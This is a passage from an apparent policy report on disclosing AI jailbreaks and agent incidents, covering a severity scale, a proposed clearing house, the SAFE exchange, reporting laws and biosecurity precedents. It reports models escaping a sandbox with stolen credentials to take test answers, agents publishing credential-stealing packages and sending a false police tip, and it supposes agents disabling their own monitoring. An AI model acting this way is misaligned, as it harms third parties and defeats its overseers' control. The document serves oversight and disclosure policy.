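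Anthropic, Amazon and the government then reviewed the evidence together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

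Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and said Anthropic was not paying her, read the report and offered some independent support. In an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she judged that the report showed "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This evidence favours Anthropic's view of the finding, though the government's letter contained no reasoning to weigh against it.

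The dispute was partly a failure of procedure. The government acted on a report about Anthropic's model before the two sides had agreed on what the report showed, and they had no common measure of severity. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, let them test new safeguards independently, and give designated government partners earlier access to models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

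Anthropic also opened the cyber reporting programme for Fable 5. Participants don't sign an NDA or receive a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the freer terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic kept its biology programme closed even though the risk there is no less severe. Another possible explanation is that weapon instructions stay dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them is fixed. That would justify keeping the instructions and perhaps the prompts secret, but not a ban on revealing that a fixed jailbreak had existed.

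### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

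| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do as much | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
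| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Raters can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough on its own, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

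*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples at both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Another of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model and used it to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero for capability gain because it gave attackers something new. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

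A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair one model, but it is a poor measure of the total danger from all models. If five developers release models with the same weakness, each can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other four models share the weakness.

The Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, since other models did the same work. If such a scale had been in place in June, the dispute might have been about which models to compare and how reliably each had to reproduce the result. Those questions are easier to test than whether Fable 5 was "jailbroken", but the answers would still have decided the rating.

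A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and higher once someone posts it online. This reflects the immediate danger, but if developers fix the highest-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher who reports privately may wait longer than one who publishes.

### Disagreements and adoption

The draft names nobody to settle disagreements between raters. A developer benefits from a low score, a researcher hoping for a reward benefits from a high one, and a government may know about threats that neither can see. They could disagree about any of the four scores or about whether to raise the total. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that a finding one developer puts in its top category may barely interest another. A shared scale alone does not give either developer the final say.

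In late November, Anthropic still called the jailbreak severity scale an early draft. It has said it will immediately put temporary protections in place for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids. It has not set repair times for the lower levels.

In September, OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners, reported a different measure, the refusal rate. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also describes internal and external jailbreak testing without using the CJS scale. OpenAI could report both measures, because a refusal rate shows how often a model resists a chosen set of attacks and a CJS level rates a single successful attack.

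### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could start making now. The first is narrower NDAs, which would explicitly permit researchers to notify governments and any other developers whose models have the same weakness. Researchers would also be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix.

Developers would also publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to judge whether a jailbreak qualified as severe. Ideally, a researcher who disputed a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. This would add the appeal process that the CJS draft lacks and let outsiders see whether a company habitually graded jailbreaks too low.

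Reporting channels would also stay open all year and cover several kinds of harm. OpenAI's July change partly achieves this, and Anthropic already ran its biology bounty continuously, but both programmes cover only biology and require approval. Finally, developers would regularly exchange jailbreak data and fixes, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already agreed to do.

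In the medium term, an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC would handle reports in four steps:

1. It checks the reporter's identity, sets suitable confidentiality terms and accepts the report.
2. It grades the jailbreak against a common rubric, with outside specialists checking whether the output is really dangerous.
3. It notifies all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix.
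4. After the embargo, it helps the reporter publish with credit, pays a bounty and adds the case to public statistics on the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks.

In June, this procedure would have given Anthropic and the government the same report and severity grade on the same day. Officials could have weighed an independent assessment against the company's, though the Commerce Department would still have been free to act.

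Barton-Cooper and Gleave both test models for jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better terms, and some of their evidence is personal experience. But their complaint about NDAs is easy to check because both companies have published the relevant terms.

### Obstacles to a clearing house

Google doubts that jailbreaks belong in a vulnerability programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for content problems. Google has also said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024, saying that model safety problems were not discrete bugs that its staff could fix directly.

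Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable case partly supports them, since Anthropic blocked the reported method within weeks. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless work, and one of the two researchers had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. With that many jailbreaks, paying for each one achieves little unless the reports help developers block whole groups of them. Google's argument is therefore stronger against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting reports. A developer could use reports in long-term research without promising to pay for them or fix each jailbreak.

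Open channels also attract bad reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze a bounty for open-source software in October 2026 amid a flood of poor AI-generated submissions. Checking a jailbreak can take even more work than checking a software bug, because a specialist may have to decide whether instructions for a weapon would work. The clearing house could require evidence from repeated attempts before accepting a report, but it would then have to store a larger number of dangerous transcripts.

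Someone could steal those transcripts, and recipients could leak them. Unlike FLARE-AI, a clearing house would have to keep some record to grade jailbreaks and manage embargoes. It could delete harmful outputs after grading and send each developer only the prompts that work on its own models.

Under the current arrangements, many people who find jailbreaks publish them on the social network X. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. NDAs may also discourage some capable testers from joining the official programmes, though the evidence for this is mostly a few comments on Hacker News, an online forum.

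Fear of lawsuits could also keep developers from joining a clearing house, because it would hold its own record of each warning, outside their control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies worry about liability, citing OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from its support, and Anthropic lobbied against the bill. The episode shows concern about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Legal risk could even encourage developers to cooperate, because a developer that had ignored a dated warning from an independent body would be in a weak position in court.

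Under the proposal, participating developers would fund the bounties. The clearing house would also need money for specialists, secure storage and staff who could respond quickly. If it relied on voluntary contributions, it would have a reason to grade leniently, since a dissatisfied company could leave. If it relied on the US government, foreign developers and researchers might worry that a report would lead to another export order. Multi-year fees, agreed before the clearing house graded anything, would make it more independent, but companies that exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes may not want to fund a shared one.

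Anthropic already lets researchers warn other developers about cyber jailbreaks. It could add the same permission to its biology NDA now, without creating a new institution.

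## The proposed SAFE incident exchange and the reporting laws

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would handle deliberate jailbreaks, but in July 2026 two AI companies disclosed break-ins that no person had intended. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, during a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software vulnerabilities to take the test's answers from servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that three models had attacked targets during evaluations that were connected to the internet because of a configuration error.

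The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched between the two disclosures, published a draft response on 4 August. Its proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of such incidents, look for recurring failures and recommend protections. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters, so one of the victims helped write the proposal. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, so the two companies whose incidents prompted the draft would not have to report to SAFE.

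The draft is in the alliance's public GitHub repository, where anyone can comment on it or suggest changes. On 2 September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). After the move, the alliance's own site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and its deadlines were not binding at that stage.

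### Events that members would report

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

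Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member whose agent mistook a real target for a simulated one would still have to report the event, but could give the mistake as an explanation. Without this rule, the exchange would miss the kind of incident that led to its creation. Anthropic's evaluators had not meant to attack anyone, but one of the attacks reached a real cybersecurity company, which needed to know about it as much as if it had been deliberate. Unauthorised access is also easier to establish from records than an operator's or a model's beliefs.

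US agencies have since set a different boundary for what counts as an incident. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if the primary cause is an adversary, such as someone who plants hidden instructions in a web page.

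An event can therefore be reportable under one scheme but not the other. If an attacker hijacks a company's agent and uses it to break into a bank, the company would have to tell SAFE, but the break-in would not be a control incident. If an agent switches off its own monitoring inside the developer's network, that is a control incident, but SAFE would receive a report only if the event fell within its near-miss category.

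Some cases are unclear even under one definition. Between May and August, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications through a State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it could not load the copy and found the real form instead. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident. It is harder to decide whether it was unauthorised access in SAFE's sense, because the form was on a live public website and the department said its systems were never compromised.

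Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that such failures need their own channel. When a model uses access it should not have had, he says, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). This is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI's models also exploited ordinary bugs that vendors can patch. But patching those bugs would not explain why the models left the sandbox.

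Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, in line with safety research in other industries. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to leave out, because usually only the operator can see that its agent tried to break in and failed, while the victim of a successful break-in may discover it independently.

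### From a confidential report to a public one

Suppose a company called Kestrel discovers on Monday 4 January 2027 that one of its agents has entered a supplier's customer database. Kestrel had told the agent to test the security of Kestrel's own website, and the agent found a leaked password that also worked at the supplier. The table combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report, counted from the day of discovery.

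| Deadline | Step | Kestrel's date |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisation whose system the agent entered | 4 January |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 7 January |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report | 8 January |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 3 February |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | 4 April |

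The supplier can change the password on the first day. Kestrel meanwhile preserves the evidence: the agent's prompts, its trace (a step-by-step record of what it did), the tools it called, its permissions and credentials, the versions of the model and safeguards, and any human approvals. SAFE's reviewers would look beyond the model and ask, among other things, whether a cloud, testing or data company had undermined a control that Kestrel relied on.

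In February Kestrel could tell the public that its agent had used a leaked password to enter another company's database, and how long it had stayed there. The password, the trace and the customer records would remain confidential. If other members reported similar failures, SAFE could publish a test that anyone could run or a rule that software could enforce. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, the draft's possible recommendations for such cases include blocking an agent's network connections by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain.

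The timetable works only if the operator notices the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. If the deadlines run from detection, as in the Kestrel example, a member could meet all of them and still leave a victim uninformed for months. Poor monitoring would even give the member more time to report. To prevent this, SAFE could require members to check their agents' records at fixed intervals.

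The 30-day report could also break an embargo. If an agent gets in through an unknown bug in another company's software, that company might have 90 days to fix it under a policy such as Project Zero's. A full public account after 30 days would reveal the bug to attackers, possibly before it was fixed. The draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so Kestrel could omit the bug or wait. That exception is necessary, but a company that wanted to publish nothing could probably find a legal or investigative reason in most cases.

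### What protects reporters in aviation

SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The US space agency NASA has run ASRS since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that licenses pilots and can suspend them. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone for what they contain.

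NASA's analysts read each report, return a slip to the reporter as proof of filing, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty if the reporter filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, had no other violation in the previous five years, and meets certain other conditions.

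*Flight recorders without immunity*, from the newsletter of TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, attributes more than a million reports to this combination of an independent custodian, a waiver of penalties and the removal of names. It finds none of the three in SAFE. The draft calls for independent governance in which no vendor controls the findings, but a nervous company does not yet have a custodian it can trust with its records. SAFE also cannot waive penalties, because regulators have not agreed to give up any powers and government agencies would take part only as "non-controlling observers".

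Removing names from reports would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an account of a missed altitude could describe any of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a report about hundreds of agents escaping a hacking test could identify the company even without naming it. In any case, the affected organisation would have to know whose agent had entered its system.

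Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent acts, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison combines two separate parts of aviation safety, since flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) uses people's written accounts and does not protect anyone who reports an accident. Congress protects accident investigations differently, by barring the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

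SAFE would ask for both a candid account and a full recording of each event, including those with victims. The success of ASRS is therefore good evidence for a confidential channel for near misses, but weak evidence that companies would volunteer full records of break-ins. SAFE could handle the two separately, with a custodian to remove names from near-miss reports and an investigator to examine break-ins.

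### Preserved evidence in court

If the supplier sues Kestrel, the supplier's lawyers can ask for relevant records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. Those records could include everything Kestrel kept for SAFE. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish concludes that companies will therefore keep quiet. Hoefer argues that a report of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew would help other developers prevent a similar failure, but would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew.

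This objection is weaker for serious break-ins, because Kestrel would have to keep most of the evidence even if SAFE did not exist. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's guide, says that US companies must preserve relevant prompts and outputs once they reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. A company whose agent has broken into someone else's database should anticipate one. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) adds that courts apply their usual discovery rules to such data, though they can refuse disproportionate requests.

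The objection is stronger for near misses. When an agent fails to get in, there is no victim who might sue, so the company can often delete the logs on its normal schedule. Under SAFE, it would keep some of them and write a report on what nearly happened. If another of its agents later succeeded, a plaintiff could use those records to argue that the company had known of the danger. Legal risk would therefore discourage the reports that Krell thinks would be most useful. A company that shared a lawyer-led investigation with SAFE could also lose the right to keep that investigation out of court.

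The alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing threat information to overcome these fears. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The people he had heard from had not yet had to file a damaging report. Companies that already share threat information also mostly describe what an attacker did, which is less awkward than describing what their own product did to someone else.

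Companies sometimes disclose incidents without legal protection, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through a mix of company disclosures, independent research, breached companies and government testers. It recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for candid early reports.

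A narrow safe harbour, modelled on the rule for accident investigations, could keep the SAFE report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to victims. The supplier could then still prove what Kestrel's agent had done, and Kestrel would have less reason to leave its mistakes out of the report. The safe harbour would need legislation, because a private exchange cannot bind the courts.

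### What the law already requires

SAFE would not replace legal reporting duties, and one event can trigger several of them. The table covers four laws, with separate rows for two duties in the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Limits on publication | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are using a vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours and details in 72; final report 14 days after a remedy is available, or a month after the details for an incident | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The maker must inform affected users; the response team can delay passing the report on | 11 September 2026 |
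| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | Authorities must protect confidential information | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involves one of the most advanced general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | As for Article 73 | 2 August 2025 |
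| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | A maker learns of a vulnerability in its network product | Two days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Generally none before a fix; undisclosed details may not go abroad except to the product's maker | 1 September 2021 |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involves a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if the danger is imminent | The public receives an annual aggregate | 1 January 2026 |

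The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including a coding assistant that people install, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. China's rules apply whether or not anyone has exploited a vulnerability, so they can require a report much earlier than the European law.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces the general rule that a company must report a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The company must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link between its system and the incident. Companies do not yet have to comply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until the dates in the table.

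The reporting duty already applies to advanced general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's reporting template and notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept fixed deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts these graduated deadlines with the single 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act.

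The laws have a different purpose from SAFE, which is intended to support learning without blame. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as both an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. A company might therefore write a guarded report for the regulator and a frank one for SAFE, and then have to explain the differences if a court obtained both.

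### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, but its duty to do so was uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for complete AI systems and never adapted it for models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face plausibly fits only "harm to property", which here seems to mean physical property.

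The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, and give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a breach can count when the model is the attacker. This reading is sensible because a regulator cannot supervise models whose attacks it never hears about, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

The Act's reach is also uncertain because it mainly covers models on the EU market. The main attacker in the Hugging Face incident was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

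In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office, and LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why. Two cases are too few to show how developers generally interpret the duty to report, but they show that a company can report one attack by its agents and not another.

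California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for a report, according to GovAI. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The catastrophic category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which a developer cannot judge with confidence.

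LawAI recommends replacing these tests with events that a company can observe, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. It also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they cannot avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

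Even a report that meets the threshold may not reach other developers whose models might fail in the same way. California can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers. The EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. SAFE could fill that gap if the companies with the most relevant incidents joined.

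### When reporting duties break an embargo

The Chinese rules have already complicated one disclosure. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4Shell vulnerability to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the affected software. In December the Chinese ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information, because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

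A flaw in an AI product could create more conflicts. Suppose Harrier, an invented company that sells a coding assistant in the EU and China, learns on 1 March 2027 that hidden text in a file can make the assistant run commands on a user's computer. A researcher at a Chinese university found the flaw. Three other companies' assistants have the same weakness, and all four companies agree to say nothing publicly until 30 May, 90 days later.

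Harrier must report the vulnerability to the Chinese ministry by 3 March, even though no fix exists. The ministry's platform then passes the information to a police-run notification centre and to China's national response team. The other three companies may object that reporting the flaw shares their unfixed weakness with a foreign government, and Western security researchers have long warned that such reports could reach Chinese intelligence services. The researcher can send the details to Harrier because it makes the product, but cannot send them to CERT/CC. CERT/CC could have helped as a coordinator, but it must learn about the flaw from somebody else.

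The European duty begins only if someone exploits the flaw. If Harrier discovers an attack on 20 April, it must warn the authorities by the next day and send details by 23 April. The national team that receives the report normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries, but it can delay this during a coordinated disclosure. Legislators added such safeguards after security experts warned that a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities would tempt spies and criminals.

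The delay does not remove Harrier's separate duty to inform affected users. A notice telling them to stop opening files from strangers would protect them, but it could also lead attackers to the other three assistants. Harrier can limit this risk by describing the precaution and leaving out the attack method, but it can't promise its partners complete silence until 30 May.

Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would require a report. The assistant is probably not a high-risk system, the Article 73 duty would not yet apply, and nobody has been hurt. Harrier would have to tell SAFE within four business days if it were a member and a hijacked assistant had entered another company's systems.

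An embargo agreement can't override these laws, but the four companies could write one that accounts for them. They could list the authorities each must report to and agree to warn one another before filing. They could also agree that the embargo ends for all of them if one has to alert its users. The Chinese ban on sending details to foreign coordinators would still apply, leaving the researcher with fewer people to tell.

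### Competition law and export controls

Members of an exchange such as SAFE often compete with one another, and competition law restricts what competitors may agree on. The legal risk is small when Kestrel describes a break-in. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The risk would grow if members discussed prices or release dates, or if SAFE recommended controls that only its largest members could supply. SAFE's draft calls for independent governance, which would reduce the risk if the alliance put it into practice.

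Export controls have a clearer record of discouraging disclosure. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export rules, added controls on technology for developing intrusion software. Two years later HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers showed vendors new ways to break into mobile phones. According to the event's organiser, HP's lawyers found it too difficult to handle the contest's exploits under the new rules. The member countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents in 2017, after years of complaints from security researchers.

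That exemption would probably cover a technical report about an agent's break-in, but it was not written to cover access to the model that carried out the break-in. Under an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, a SAFE reviewer with a foreign passport could read Kestrel's report but not rerun the incident on the model.

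## Restricted release in biology

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers in sharing materials with approved people but not the public. In 2012 the US government failed to arrange such access for two influenza papers. Human genome databases have routinely provided it for years, and in 2025 a non-profit began providing it for a study of AI and biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate harm with biological agents.

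### The H5N1 papers of 2011–2012

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both described altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

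The board thought health officials needed to know that such a virus was possible, but feared that the experimental details would help someone make one. It recommended publishing the conclusions without those details. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this advice unprecedented. It was not binding on the journals. According to a National Academies timeline, the US government promised to work on giving people with a legitimate need secure access to the missing details.

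Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors would not decide whether to redact the papers until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the full versions. No system for this existed, although John Steinbruner, a security scholar, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier and realised that the government would need one.

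Officials had a few months to build a system for restricted access. They would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers and health officials qualified, then trust all of them to keep the details secret. Participants at a February 2012 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on the papers judged the plan impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, and favoured full publication.

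The law was another obstacle to controlled access. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes many of the unresolved questions as legal ones. US export rules, for example, generally exempt research that scientists are free to publish. Details withheld for security reasons could lose that exemption, and sending them to a laboratory abroad might then require a licence. If a federal agency held copies, it would also need legal grounds to refuse freedom of information requests for them. Export law affected even ordinary publication when the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain a licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*.

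At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarifications. The majority now thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that withholding the details would damage international cooperation on influenza. The six dissenters still considered Fouchier's paper directly useful for causing harm. The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, as Akst reported in *The Scientist*, and the papers appeared in May and June.

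NSABB changed its view of the danger just as the access plan was collapsing, so the outcome does not show which mattered more. Both the majority and the dissenters saw a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The board also concluded that institutions should identify such risks early in a project.

### Open and controlled genomic data

Databases of human genomes restrict access mainly to protect privacy, because a person's DNA can identify them even without their name attached. *About data access*, from the US biomedical research platform BioData Catalyst, describes an open tier for information that is not unique to one person, such as summaries across many people, and a controlled tier for more identifying data.

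Some databases add a registered tier between the two. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, explain that a registered user signs in, shows that they are a genuine researcher and accepts the conditions of use. Nobody reviews the individual project, so registered access involves much less checking than controlled access.

A data access committee usually controls the most sensitive tier. For example, a researcher who wants genomic data from melanoma patients sends the committee a request that describes her project. The committee verifies her identity and checks that the project fits what the patients agreed to. If it approves, she and her university sign a data use agreement. She can then download the data or, at some databases, analyse it on a secure system without taking a copy. According to ImmPort, an immunology database,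 federal employees review the requests at US government repositories that follow the current federal standards.

### The Data Use Ontology

Much of a committee's work is interpreting consent forms, and committees interpret the same words differently. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili et al., 2021) reports that some committees read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. A university scientist developing a drug for sale could therefore be given the data by one committee and refused it by another.

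The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, approved the Data Use Ontology in 2019 to reduce such differences. The ontology is a vocabulary of 25 terms that also records how the terms relate to one another. Some terms are permissions, such as "disease specific research", and others are modifiers that add a limit or requirement to a permission.

The terms form a hierarchy that software can use. If the melanoma researcher searches by purpose, she sees datasets cleared for melanoma research, for any health research, or for research in general. When she applies, a program can compare her project's code with the dataset's and recommend a decision.

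In one evaluation, the vocabulary covered about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined, which is good evidence that a short list can express most of the conditions people write. Software using it would not necessarily decide 96% of requests correctly, and no vocabulary can detect an applicant who lies about a project.

By February 2021 custodians had applied the terms to more than 200,000 datasets. One Japanese network that counts every sample as a dataset accounted for 203,900 of these, so the total overstates how widely institutions had adopted the terms. The other six custodians with available figures had labelled 2,544 datasets between them. Researchers were also slow to use the labels for searching. Only 2.6% of those who applied for one British collection of cancer data between April and October 2020 had used the search tool based on the ontology.

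### Carrying an approval between institutions

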